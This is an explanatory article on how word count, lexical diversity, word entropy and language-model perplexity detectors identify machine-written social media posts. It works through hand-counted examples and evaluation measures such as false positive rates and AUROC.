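# Perplexity Proxies, Word Count and Lexical Diversity as Detectors of Machine-Written Text on Social Platforms

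## What these measures count and how a detector is judged

Machine-written text is text that a large language model produced, whether a person or an automated account posted it. A detector is a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. Many of the best-known detectors run a language model over the text. Others need less computation because they use statistics that a short script can calculate: word count, average word length, lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is), and a proxy for perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts the text, so predictable text has low perplexity).

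Researchers began compiling lists of such statistics soon after ChatGPT appeared. Schaaff, Schlippe and Mindner (2023), in *Classification of Human- and AI-Generated Texts for English, French, German, and Spanish*, tested 37 features on short articles, including the number of words, the number of distinct words and perplexity from the language model GPT-2. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, applied this approach to human and machine replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit, computing word count, average word length, type-token ratio (distinct words divided by all words) and a perplexity proxy.

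A language model is a program that predicts how likely each word is to come next, given the words before it. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "So long and thanks for", where the next word is likely to be "all" and unlikely to be "of". The program writes by picking a word at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the step.

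Text generated by a language model leans toward probable words. In *Luminol-AIDetect*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) hypothesize that human writers have less regular transitions and a wider vocabulary because they have something they want to get across. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) offers some support. It compares human and machine corpora and finds a larger vocabulary and more varied phrasing in the human one. A difference between whole corpora may not be visible in a reply of fifteen words.

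### Two replies, counted by hand

Consider two invented replies to a local news account's post that the council has voted to cut a bus route. A person writes, "lol they cut the bus and then they wonder why nobody takes the bus". A chatbot asked for a reply writes, "Reliable public transport is essential for a thriving community, and cutting this route will hurt the residents who depend on the service every day."

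| | Human reply | Machine reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (all words) | 14 | 24 |
| Types (distinct words) | 11 | 23 |
| Letters | 53 | 123 |
| Average word length | 3.8 | 5.1 |

A token is one occurrence of a word, and a type is a distinct word. The person used "they", "the" and "bus" twice each, so the 14 tokens include 11 types. The machine reply repeats only "the". Average word length is the number of letters divided by the number of tokens.

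Even these simple counts depend on choices about what to count. In an earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) show that a sample sentence has 16 words, or 18 if the comma and full stop count, and that whether "They" and "they" are one type depends on the task. They also point out that "token" now has a second meaning, the pieces into which language models split text. In English these pieces are often whole words but can be smaller. A detector's minimum length of 250 tokens usually refers to these pieces, so the minimum in words is somewhat lower.

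### From a score to a flag

Each of these numbers can serve as a score, and a detector flags every text whose score falls on the machine side of a chosen threshold. With average word length as the score and a threshold of 4.5 letters, the detector flags the machine reply above but not the human one. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, a study of Reddit, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) flagged a message if its estimated probability of being machine-written was at least τ = 0.99. They chose this high threshold to keep false alarms few, accepting that they would miss a good deal of machine text.

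The true positive rate is the share of machine texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags by mistake. If a detector flags 60 of 100 machine posts and 5 of 100 human posts, its true positive rate is 60% and its false positive rate is 5%. A stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate, but it also lowers the true positive rate.

A threshold means little without its false positive rate. *Who Writes What* (2025) shows that at a threshold of 0.5, the detector Binoculars flags no human texts, while GLTR, another detector, flags 99.3% of them. It is sensible to choose an acceptable false positive rate first, such as 5%, and then find the threshold that produces it on texts known to be human, as that paper does.

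Unfortunately a threshold fitted on one sort of text doesn't carry over to another, and length alone is enough to break it. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out why for detectors that average a per-token score over the text. An average over few tokens varies more than an average over many; at a quarter of the length, the spread doubles. Suppose the threshold sits 2.33 standard deviations above the human average at 200 tokens, which means that 1% of human texts exceed it. At 50 tokens the standard deviation is twice as large, so the same threshold sits only 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and about 12% of human texts exceed it. In general, with *n* for the new length, *n*₀ for the old one, *z* for the original distance in standard deviations and Φ for the share of a bell curve lying below a given point:

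false positive rate at length *n* = 1 − Φ(*z* √(*n*/*n*₀))

Average word length is also an average over tokens, so the same arithmetic ought to apply to it.

The formula assumes that the average score for human text stays the same as texts get shorter. This holds for Binoculars, which compares how two related language models rate a text. Janga and Zhan set its threshold to give a 5% false positive rate at 200 tokens, and it flagged 29.4% of human passages ten tokens long. A second detector uses the average log-probability that GPT-2 assigns to the tokens, and its average for human text drops sharply on short passages. Its false positive rate on those passages fell to 1.0%, but it missed more machine text. A threshold set on long texts can therefore flag too much human text or miss too much machine text on short posts, depending on the measure.

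### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. The detector that wrongly flagged 5 of 100 human posts and caught 60 of 100 machine posts was right on 95 + 60 of 200 posts, or 77.5%. Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of human and machine texts. In the data behind *SlopShape* (2026), five of every six blog posts are machine-written, so a program that always answers "machine" is right 83.3% of the time. On a platform where one post in twenty is machine-written, a program that never flags anything is right 95% of the time. Pagan and colleagues avoid this problem in their main detection test by using equal numbers of human and machine replies, so guessing gives an expected accuracy of 50%.

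AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Suppose three machine replies have average word lengths of 5.1, 4.6 and 4.2, and three human replies have 4.4, 4.0 and 3.8. There are nine ways to pair a machine reply with a human one, and the machine reply has the longer words in eight of them (the exception is 4.2 against 4.4), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, measured 0.210 for one older detector, so it ranked human texts above machine texts most of the time and would have scored 0.79 if its scores were reversed.

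AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can be high even when a detector is useless at its default setting. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) documents a trained detector that separated human from machine text very well in an unfamiliar domain, but whose default threshold of 0.5 was badly wrong for that domain. AUROC can also overstate a detector's usefulness because, as *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) points out, it gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, though nobody would run a detector that flags half of all human writers.

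For that reason many papers also report the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate, usually 1%. *AEyeDE* (2026) treats this as the figure that decides whether a detector is fit to deploy where a false accusation is unacceptable. A detector can have a high AUROC and still do poorly on this measure. In Perrone and Romano's tests, the detector RADAR had an AUROC of 0.913 on text straight from a language model but caught only 66.8% of it at 1% false positives. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran 26 detectors through one pipeline in *MGTEVAL*. Plain likelihood (the average log-probability of the tokens) reached 87% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.94 but caught 30% of machine texts at 1% false positives. The test set had only about 100 human texts, so 1% of them is about one text, and the 30% is a rough figure. Still, detectors typically score much worse on this measure than on accuracy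 or AUROC.

### Why use cheap measures on posts

The usual argument for these measures is that they are practical for very large numbers of texts. La Cava and colleagues started from 38.1 million Reddit comments and 4.1 million submissions, and rejected trained neural classifiers partly because running one on every text would take too much computation. They chose Fast-DetectGPT, which still needs a small language model. At the 14.6 milliseconds per text reported by Li and colleagues, plain likelihood would need a little over six days to process 38.1 million comments one after another. DetectGPT, an older method that scores many altered copies of each text, would need more than eight months at 585 milliseconds per text.

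Those timings also weaken the argument a little. The fastest detectors in the comparison were small trained classifiers, which took about 7 milliseconds, roughly half the time of Fast-DetectGPT. "Lightweight" feature sets are not always quick. Aityan, Claster and colleagues (2025), in *A Lightweight Approach to Detection of AI-Generated Texts Using Stylometric Features*, compute 68 statistics per text, some of which require parsing the grammar, and report times under 100 milliseconds. Their method saves on hardware because it runs on an ordinary processor. Their 97% accuracy was measured on essays, which are much longer than most posts. Counting words and letters needs no parser or model and takes almost no computation.

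The need for less training data is probably the better reason to use these simple measures. A trained classifier needs labelled examples of the kind of text it will classify, and La Cava and colleagues knew of no large labelled set for Reddit. Simple measures still need some labelled examples, but choosing a threshold takes far fewer than training a neural network.

People can also interpret these measures. A neural classifier returns a probability without an explanation, but a moderator can check by hand that a reply has 24 words averaging 5.1 letters. Pagan and colleagues used a neural classifier to measure how detectable the replies were. Because it could not show which properties of the text distinguished machine-written replies, they then trained a second classifier on countable features.

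Posts are hard to classify, which Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, attribute to their short length and informal, idiosyncratic language. Links, tags and emoji can also distort the measures. If a 40-character link is added to the human reply about the bus and counted as a word, the average word length rises from 3.8 to 6.2, above the machine's 5.1, which reverses the verdict. But removing links, tags and emoji also removes evidence. Dawkins and colleagues found that unmodified models rarely write links or @mentions and overuse hashtags and emoji. For tweets from GPT-4o, the difference in emoji count alone corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.96.

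Short text length harms detection the most. La Cava and colleagues analyzed only texts of at least 250 tokens, which left 9.0 million of their 38.1 million comments. Janga and Zhan set a separate threshold for each text length to hold false positives at 5%, and Binoculars still caught only 10.5% of machine passages at ten tokens, compared with 59.1% at 200. GPT-2 log-likelihood caught 3.7% at ten tokens, less than the 5% that random flagging would catch at the same false positive rate.

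There is some evidence, however, that short texts contain usable signal when the detector has been trained on the same genre. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports AUROC values around 0.85 for trained detectors on 25-character snippets, rising to nearly 1 at 400 characters. The snippets were scientific text, and the researchers trained a separate detector for each length on that same kind of text. A detector for replies about buses, football and elections seldom has that advantage.

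### One post or a whole collection

People use these scores to judge single posts or to study whole collections. A moderator or a suspicious reader wants to know whether a particular post is machine-written, and an error affects the person who wrote it. Where machine-written posts are rare, even a small false positive rate can mean that most flagged posts were written by people. A researcher may only want to know whether a collection of posts has changed, or what share of it is machine-written, which doesn't require labeling any single post.

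A measure that classifies single replies poorly can still detect machine text across a large set of replies. Suppose human replies on some platform average 4.2 letters per word and machine replies 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.6 among individual replies in each group. The best threshold, halfway between the two averages, misclassifies about 40% of single replies. But the average over 10,000 replies has a standard error of only 0.006 letters. Even if only a tenth of those replies come from machines, the average shifts by 0.03 letters, which is five times the standard error.

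*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a computing conference, tracks vocabulary across the whole corpus on the ground that estimates for a population stay stable even when judgments about single documents do not. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) models the word patterns of known human and known machine texts, then finds the mixture of the two that makes the observed collection most probable. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares detector scores from 2021–22 with scores from 2024–25 and finds them almost identical. This result is informative for posts but weak evidence for comments, because the same study found that its detector does not reliably pick up machine-written comments.

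Averaging removes only random error. If a platform raises its character limit, or many new users with different writing habits join, word counts and word lengths will shift across millions of posts even without machine-written text. A larger sample will make the mistaken conclusion that machines caused the shift look more certain.

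## Perplexity computed with a language model

To calculate the perplexity of a text, a language model first gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Keleş and Kutlu (2025), in *TurQUaz at GenAI Detection Task 1*, give the standard formula for a text of *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token | preceding tokens))

The negative logarithm of a token's probability is its surprisal, which is high for improbable tokens. To compute perplexity, average the surprisals and take the exponential. Here is the calculation for the sentence "They cut the bus route", with invented probabilities:

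| Token | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| They | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| cut | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| bus | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| route | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The surprisals add up to 13.82 and average 2.76, so the perplexity is exp(2.76), or about 16. Perplexity would be the same if the model had 16 equally likely tokens to choose from at every step. The minimum is 1, which occurs when the model gives every token in the text a probability of 1.

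Many papers leave out the exponential and report the average surprisal (log-perplexity) or its negative, the average log-probability (plain likelihood). All three measures rank texts by predictability in the same order, so they separate human from machine text equally well.

### Why generated text tends to score low

Training adjusts a language model to give high probability to the tokens in its training text, which is the same as lowering its perplexity on that text. The model then generates text by sampling from these probabilities, so its output is mostly text to which it assigns high probability.

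The usual sampling settings favor likely tokens even more. A "temperature" below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens before each draw. At 0.7, for example, three candidate tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 69%, 26% and 5%. Other settings discard unlikely tokens, such as all those outside the top 40. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) calls these techniques biased but apparently necessary for fluent output.

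Human writers are less predictable than language models. In *Fast-DetectGPT*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) attribute this to training, in which a model learns the collective habits of many writers rather than those of any one person. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, Basani and Chen (2025) used GPT-2 to compute the surprisal of 200 human essays and 200 GPT-4 Turbo essays on comparable topics. The machine essays clustered at lower average surprisal, and their surprisal varied less from token to token.

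*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compared human answers to questions with answers from ChatGPT and Mistral-7B. Machine answers tend to be longer, so each human answer was paired with a machine answer within 20% of its word count. Perplexity from GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo models still separated the two with an AUROC of about 0.91, with machine text having the lower perplexity. Gehrmann and colleagues had already reported this direction in 2019, although *Detecting the Machine* calls it a "polarity inversion". A 2008 study had found the opposite pattern in the much cruder generated text of its day, and Gehrmann and colleagues attribute the reversal to better language models.

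### History: GLTR and GPTZero

GLTR, released in 2019, was a web tool that colored each word by its rank in a language model's predictions, with green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for anything lower. Machine text came out mostly green and yellow. Its developers tested the underlying statistics on 50 articles from each of three machine and three human sources. Average word probability under GPT-2 gave an AUROC of 0.71, with big differences between sources, and the share of words in each color band gave 0.87. In a separate experiment, 35 students distinguished human from machine text with 54% accuracy without the colors and 72% with them.

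GPTZero followed in January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT. The Daily Princetonian reported at the time that Edward Tian built it from thesis work on detection, and Michigan Public (2023) reported more than 30,000 users in the first week. GPTZero combined perplexity with "burstiness", the variation in perplexity between sentences. The idea was that people mix predictable sentences with unusual ones, while a model's sentences have more even perplexity.

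*On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023) describes GPTZero's burstiness as the standard deviation of the sentences' perplexities. If three sentences have perplexities of 12, 60 and 25, their standard deviation is about 25. For 18, 20 and 22 it is 2, which would count as a sign of machine writing. The measure needs at least two sentences, so it can't be used on the many social media posts that have only one.

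Papers define burstiness in different ways, so their figures are often not comparable. *Counter Turing Test (CT2)* (2023), for example, uses the term for the regularity of patterns in word choice, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Tian writes in *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection* that GPTZero stopped using both measures in autumn 2023, when it switched to a deep-learning system. The idea behind burstiness is still useful, however. When Baidya and colleagues trained a classifier on more than 60 features, the variation in perplexity between sentences was one of the two most useful.

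### The generating model and the measurement model

The measurement model, which computes the perplexity, is usually different from the generating model, which wrote the text. Someone checking a post rarely knows which model might have written it, and the companies behind the most popular chatbots don't release their models' full probabilities.

A perplexity value can therefore be interpreted only if the model that measured it is known. Tian's rule of thumb is that text with a perplexity above 85 is more likely than not to be human-written. When Keleş and Kutlu measured human-written English with a newer model, Llama-3.2-1B, the median was 19, so Tian's rule would have classified most of those texts as machine-written.

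The signal is also weaker when one model generates the text and another measures it, because tokens that were probable for the first may be less probable for the second. Bao and colleagues measured this loss on news, Wikipedia passages and stories. The older detector DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.99 on GPT-2's text when GPT-2 did the scoring, and 0.85 when GPT-Neo did. Their own method, Fast-DetectGPT, fell only from 0.997 to 0.983. Even plain likelihood from GPT-Neo, a small model from 2021, reached 0.94 on ChatGPT's text and 0.82 on GPT-4's. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) suggests that detection works across models because they share nearly the same architecture and much of their training data.

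It isn't clear which measurement model is best. Keleş and Kutlu tried models of up to 9 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement over small ones. Basani and Chen saw a modest gain for their method, from 0.88 with GPT-2 to 0.91 with Llama-3.1-8B. *SPADE* (2026) still runs each of its two main comparison methods with three different pairs of models. Another approach is to use a measurement model closer to the one that generated the text. *Glimpse* (2024) measures with proprietary models by estimating the probabilities they don't provide.

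Even when the models match perfectly, the detector lacks the prompt, which Hans and colleagues call the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words "capybara" and "astrophysics" are predictable given that request but very surprising without it, and the passage had a higher perplexity than the average human text. Replies on social platforms constantly have this problem, since a chatbot is given the original post but the detector usually scores the reply alone. Supplying the post as context would presumably help, but the rest of the prompt would still be missing.

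### Comparing each token with its alternatives

A detector based on plain perplexity counts every improbable token as evidence of a human author, even where no continuation was probable. The main refinements try to correct for this by comparing the chosen token with the other possible tokens at that position.

Log-rank is based on the position of each actual token when all possible next tokens are sorted from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of these positions over the text. The top token contributes 0, however uncertain the model was. If the tokens of "They cut the bus route" rank 3rd, 12th, 1st, 8th and 1st, the logarithms are 1.10, 2.48, 0, 2.08 and 0, which average 1.13. In Bao and colleagues' tests, log-rank beat likelihood by 0.90 to 0.87 when the model that generated the text also scored it. When GPT-Neo scored text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, log-rank was very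 slightly worse than likelihood.

Binoculars divides a text's log-perplexity by a baseline that it computes from two closely related models, by default two versions of Falcon-7B. Take a single position with three possible tokens. The first model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The steps are:

1. Compute the surprisal of the actual token under the first model. This is 0.51 if the text continues with the first token and 2.30 if it continues with the third.
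2. Compute the surprisal of every possible token under the second model, and average these using the first model's probabilities as weights. The result here is 0.92. Hans and colleagues call this quantity, averaged over the text, the log of the "cross-perplexity".
3. Divide the first number by the second. The first token gives 0.55 and the third gives 2.5.

Where many different tokens could plausibly come next, the baseline is high too, so an improbable token raises the ratio less. The real detector averages both values over all positions before dividing, and flags texts whose ratio is below about 0.90. The capybara passage had a ratio of 0.73, well within the range flagged as machine-written.

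Hans and colleagues report that Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts across news, creative writing and student essays, while flagging 0.01% of human ones. It misclassifies some text that models have memorized. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and Binoculars classified three of the 11 famous texts they tested as machine-written. These errors could matter on platforms where people post quotations, lyrics and slogans.

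Fast-DetectGPT subtracts a baseline where Binoculars divides by one. It keeps the text fixed and, at every position, draws thousands of alternative tokens from a model's predictions. It then compares the log-probability of the real text with the average for the alternatives, and divides the difference by their standard deviation:

score = (log-probability of the text − average for the alternatives) / standard deviation for the alternatives

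With the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average log-probability of a randomly drawn token is −0.90. The first token, at −0.51, is 0.39 above that average, and the third, at −2.30, is 1.40 below it. Over whole passages, human text scores around 0 and machine text around 3. The average and standard deviation can be calculated directly from the model's probabilities, so drawing tokens is optional.

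When the same model does the sampling and the scoring, the numerator of Fast-DetectGPT's score is the passage's log-likelihood plus its entropy, which is the average surprisal implied by the model's own predictions. The word entropy in the next section is a different measure and needs no language model. When the model that generated the text also scored it, entropy alone had an average AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing, likelihood alone had 0.87, and Fast-DetectGPT had 0.99. Entropy is useless by itself but very useful for interpreting likelihood, because it measures how predictable the passage should be.

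Researchers keep adding variants. La Cava and Tagarelli shuffle a text and measure how its perplexity changes. One of their features, a ratio of perplexities, separates human-written from machine-written news almost completely, but it works less well on Reddit text and hardly at all on scientific abstracts. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) derives a reward score from related models and reports an average of 91.77% on the DetectRL benchmark, higher than log-likelihood, log-rank and Binoculars.

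### DivEye and the fluctuation of surprisal

Two texts with the same perplexity can have very different patterns of surprisal. One may stay near the average throughout, while the other alternates between very predictable and very odd words. Basani and Chen's detector, DivEye, tries to capture this pattern with nine numbers:

- the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the surprisals (the last two describe how lopsided the distribution is and how heavy its tails are)
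- the mean and variance of the changes from one token to the next
- the variance, entropy and autocorrelation of the changes in those changes

In the five-token example, the surprisals change by +1.39, −3.91, +3.22 and −2.53. The changes in those changes are −5.30, +7.13 and −5.74. A classifier learns from labelled examples how to combine the nine numbers. According to Basani and Chen, the last group contributed most to its decisions, at 39%. The mean of the changes seems to add little information, because the surprisals in between cancel out when the changes are summed, so the mean depends only on the first token, the last token and the length.

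DivEye's AUROC averaged 0.92 over six tests on MAGE, a benchmark with texts from many domains and models. In the test that mixed all domains and generating models, it scored 0.88, against 0.71 for Binoculars and 0.70 for Fast-DetectGPT. On another benchmark, RAID, it caught 93.6% of machine text at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 79% for Binoculars.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because DivEye's classifier was trained on each benchmark's training texts, while Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT don't need such training. When both the domain and the generating model were new, DivEye's AUROC was 0.87, and that of another detector, BiScope, was 0.92. DivEye also misclassified about 30% of the human texts in that test, which is far too many for judging individual writers. The paper also presents DivEye as a way to improve other detectors, but in the mixed test, its combination with Binoculars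 scored 0.87, slightly below DivEye alone. Combining it with BiScope raised the score to 0.93.

### LLMDet's stored probabilities

All these methods run a language model on every text. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *LLMDet*, avoid this by running the models in advance. They had each of several models generate thousands of texts and collected the most frequent sequences of two to four tokens. For each sequence, they gave the model all but the last token and stored its probabilities for the most likely next tokens. The resulting dictionary might record that after "the bus" the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.30 and "route" 0.25.

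To score a new text, LLMDet looks up each token's probability given the few tokens before it and averages the negative logarithms. Wu and colleagues call the result "proxy perplexity", although it is a log-perplexity because their formula omits the exponential. It is a rough approximation because it ignores everything but the last few tokens and most possible sequences are not in the dictionary. But it estimates what a particular model would predict, which a count of the words in the text cannot do. LLMDet computes one value per model and gives these values to a classifier, which attributes the text to a person or to one of eight models or model families.

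Proxy perplexity was about five times faster than true perplexity but less accurate. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 88.1%, compared with 94.7% for true perplexity. For human text, LLMDet achieved 98.5% precision and 99.0% recall, but these figures probably overstate its accuracy. The human texts were answers from a question-and-answer dataset, while the machine texts were continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs and news articles, so the classifier may have learned to tell genres apart. Wu and colleagues also found weak performance on some short texts and added a correction for length. The dictionaries cover models such as GPT-2, OPT and the first LLaMA, and adding a closed model requires its owner's cooperation.

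### Results across models and languages

*Counter Turing Test (CT2)* is an early source for the common worry that perplexity will stop detecting machine-written text as models improve. The study prompted 15 models with *New York Times* tweets and compared their output with human text on the same topics. It concludes that larger models, from GPT-3 onward, closely resemble human writers in perplexity, while smaller ones such as XLNet are easy to tell apart from them.

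The paper's averages for three of the models do not fit that conclusion very well. OPT's text averaged 43.5 against 46.8 for human text, and XLNet's averaged 104.1 against 106.8, with standard deviations of around 60. So XLNet, supposedly easy to detect, was about as close to human text as OPT. Only GPT-2 showed a clear gap, 76.3 against 143.2. The printed formula also combines a natural exponential with base-2 logarithms, which would inflate the values, so they should not be compared with those in other papers.

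Later data on model size are hard to reconcile with the claim that stronger models have human-like perplexity. Keleş and Kutlu used Llama-3.2-1B to compute perplexity for the texts of a 2025 detection competition. Median perplexity was 19.8 for human text, 6.0 for GPT-4 and 7.3 for GPT-4o. The older open model BLOOMZ was closer to human text, at 12.1. Differences in what the models were writing about may explain some of this.

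Language made a bigger difference. These are the median perplexities for five of the languages:

| Language | Machine text | Human text |
|---|---|---|
| English | 9.7 | 19.3 |
| Chinese | 11.7 | 57.7 |
| Urdu | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| German | 11.4 | 11.1 |
| Russian | 11.4 | 8.3 |

In German, human and machine texts have almost the same perplexity, and in Russian the human texts are more predictable than the machine texts. Using a single threshold for all five languages would be a mistake, because a threshold of 10 would flag most of the human texts in Urdu and miss most of the machine texts in Chinese.

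Keleş and Kutlu conclude that perplexity is of limited use when texts come from many models and languages. Their main evidence is that adding it to a trained classifier barely changed the F1 score, which rose from 0.973 to 0.974 in English and stayed at 0.972 in the multilingual task. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the classifier was already nearly always right and had little room to improve. Including perplexity also did not prevent the multilingual system's score from falling to 0.64 on the competition's test set, where the mix of languages was very different and about a fifth of the texts were in Russian.

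### Why a short post gives a noisy average

Log-perplexity is a per-token average, so it varies more in short texts, where a single token can dominate the result. If "shelter", with a probability of 0.0025, replaced "route" in "They cut the bus route", the perplexity would rise from 16 to 40. The same substitution in a 200-token text would raise it by about 2%.

The English medians above, 9.7 and 19.3, are 0.69 apart on the natural-log scale. If token surprisal has a standard deviation of 2 (an invented but reasonable figure), the average over 16 tokens has a standard error of 0.5. Even with a threshold halfway between the two medians, chance alone would misclassify about a quarter of human posts and a quarter of machine posts. With 400 tokens, the standard error falls to 0.1 and such errors almost vanish. Real texts also differ in topic and style, and longer posts do not remove those differences.

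A second problem with short posts is that the model has little or no context for the first few tokens. It therefore assigns them low probabilities whether a person or a machine wrote them, and they make up much of a 15-token reply.

The refinements also have trouble with short texts. Fast-DetectGPT adds up the differences over all tokens and divides by a standard deviation that grows only with the square root of the length. If machine passages of 200 tokens score 3 on average, passages of 20 tokens from the same model should score about 0.95, much closer to the human average of 0. For a five-token text, DivEye has to compute a variance, an entropy and an autocorrelation from only three numbers.

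*CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) tested some of these methods on 12,000 short social media texts about disasters, half of them machine-written. The 14 configurations of Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and direct questions to chatbots had AUROCs between 0.402 and 0.517, which is close to chance. With a threshold chosen to keep false positives low, the best configuration caught 3.6% of the machine-written texts. The shortness of the texts probably doesn't fully explain these results, because Zhou and Zhan had also fine-tuned the generating model and used a language model to proofread half of the human posts.

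## Word entropy used in place of perplexity

Some studies use word entropy, which can be computed from the text alone, without running a language model. Pagan and colleagues use it as their perplexity proxy. *Adaptive Communication*, a study of vocabulary across languages, describes it as the uncertainty about which word will come up when we draw one at random from a text. Entropy is 0 when a text is one word repeated, and highest when every word occurs only once.

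### The formula

For a text of *N* words in which a given word occurs *n* times, that word's share of the text is *p* = *n*/*N*. Word entropy is a sum over the distinct words:

H = −Σ *p* log *p*

Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Since log *p* = log *n* − log *N*, and the counts *n* add up to *N*, the formula becomes:

H = log *N* − (1/*N*) Σ *n* log *n*

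A word that occurs once adds nothing to the last sum, because log 1 = 0. So if no word repeats, H = log *N*, and the "perplexity proxy" is just the word count on a logarithmic scale. All 15-word replies without a repeated word have the same word entropy, regardless of topic or author.

Take two more invented replies about the bus route. The first has 12 words and no repeats: "Nobody asked drivers, who now start an hour earlier for less money." Its entropy is log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits. The second has 24 words: "The council cut the route to save money, but people need a bus to reach work and the council knows how much it matters." It uses "the" three times and "council" and "to" twice each, so the calculation is:

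H = log₂ 24 − (3 log₂ 3 + 2 log₂ 2 + 2 log₂ 2)/24 = 4.58 − 0.36 = 4.22 bits

Here are both replies, together with the human and machine replies from the first section:

| Reply | Words | Distinct words | Type-token ratio | H (bits) | H / log₂ *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody asked drivers…" | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | 3.58 | 1.00 |
| "The council cut…" | 24 | 20 | 0.83 | 4.22 | 0.92 |
| "lol they cut the bus…" (human) | 14 | 11 | 0.79 | 3.38 | 0.89 |
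| "Reliable public transport…" (machine) | 24 | 23 | 0.96 | 4.50 | 0.98 |

The council reply is more diverse than the drivers reply by word entropy but less diverse by type-token ratio, as usually happens when texts differ in length. Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2024), in *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, studied six collections of more than a billion words each, three of them made up of tweets. As they took larger samples, the type-token ratio fell and word entropy rose.

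Unlike the type-token ratio, entropy depends on how evenly a text uses its words. Suppose two ten-word texts each contain two distinct words, so both have a type-token ratio of 0.2. The first text uses each word five times and has an entropy of 1 bit. The second uses one word nine times and the other once, and has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

In short posts, length affects word entropy (H) much more than repetition does. Going from 8 to 40 words without repeats raises H by 2.3 bits. In a 40-word reply that uses one word three times and three others twice each, the repetition lowers H by only 0.27 bits. A 20-word post with three words used twice each has almost the same entropy (4.02 bits) as a 16-word post with no repeats (4.00 bits).

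### How it differs from language-model perplexity

The name "perplexity proxy" has some basis. *Entropy and Perplexity*, a textbook page from Emory University, derives perplexity as 2 raised to the power of a per-word entropy. Word entropy fits the same formula if the text's own word frequencies replace the language model's predictions. In the council reply, "the" then has a probability of 3/24 regardless of the words before it. The resulting "perplexity", 2^H, is 18.6 for the council reply and exactly 12 for the 12-word reply.

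Word entropy takes its probabilities from the same text it is used to score, so it contains no information about which words are common in general or which tend to follow each other. A language model used to measure perplexity has learned this from a huge amount of other text.

Shuffling a text leaves its word entropy unchanged, because the word counts stay the same. "They cut the bus route" and "route the they bus cut" both have an entropy of 2.32 bits, though the second is far less predictable to a language model. The shuffling detector by La Cava and Tagarelli depends on this drop in predictability, so it couldn't work with word entropy.

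In *Universal Entropy of Word Ordering Across Linguistic Families*, Montemurro and Zanette (2011) measured how much word order adds to the predictability of text, using 7,077 texts in eight languages. English texts averaged 9.1 bits per word when shuffled and 5.7 bits in their original order. Word entropy does not measure this difference, which was 3.4 bits per word in English and between 3.0 and 3.6 in the other languages.

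Word entropy also ignores which words the text contains. In the previous section, changing "route" to "shelter" raised the perplexity of the five-word sentence from 16 to 40. Its word entropy stays at 2.32 bits, the same as for any five different nonsense words. In *Studying Lexical Dynamics and Language Change via Generalized Entropies*, Koplenig, Wolfer and Müller-Spitzer (2019) analyzed 237 million words from the German magazine *Der Spiegel*. For copyright reasons, they released the data with a number in place of each distinct word. Anyone can still compute the exact word entropy from those numbers, but a language model would need the actual words to compute perplexity.

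### Why the sign can reverse

Low language-model perplexity suggests that a text was written by a machine. But machine text often has higher word entropy than human text, because chatbots tend to be wordy and longer texts have higher entropy. In the table above, the machine reply has 4.50 bits and the human "lol" reply has 3.38. Someone who read low entropy as a sign of machine text, as with perplexity, would flag the human reply.

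Whether human or machine text has higher word entropy depends on which is longer. If the prompt limits a chatbot to one sentence and people on the platform write whole paragraphs, the machine text will have lower word entropy. The difference then has the same sign as the difference in perplexity, but only because the machine text is shorter.

Besides length, a reversal could also arise because a text can have a varied vocabulary and still be predictable from context. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, compared 9,279 Wikipedia articles with their counterparts in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that a language model rewrites and expands from Wikipedia. The Grokipedia articles had higher word entropy, even after normalization. But they were also slightly more predictable by another measure, since the compression program gzip, given the first half of an article,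 needed slightly fewer bytes to store the second half.
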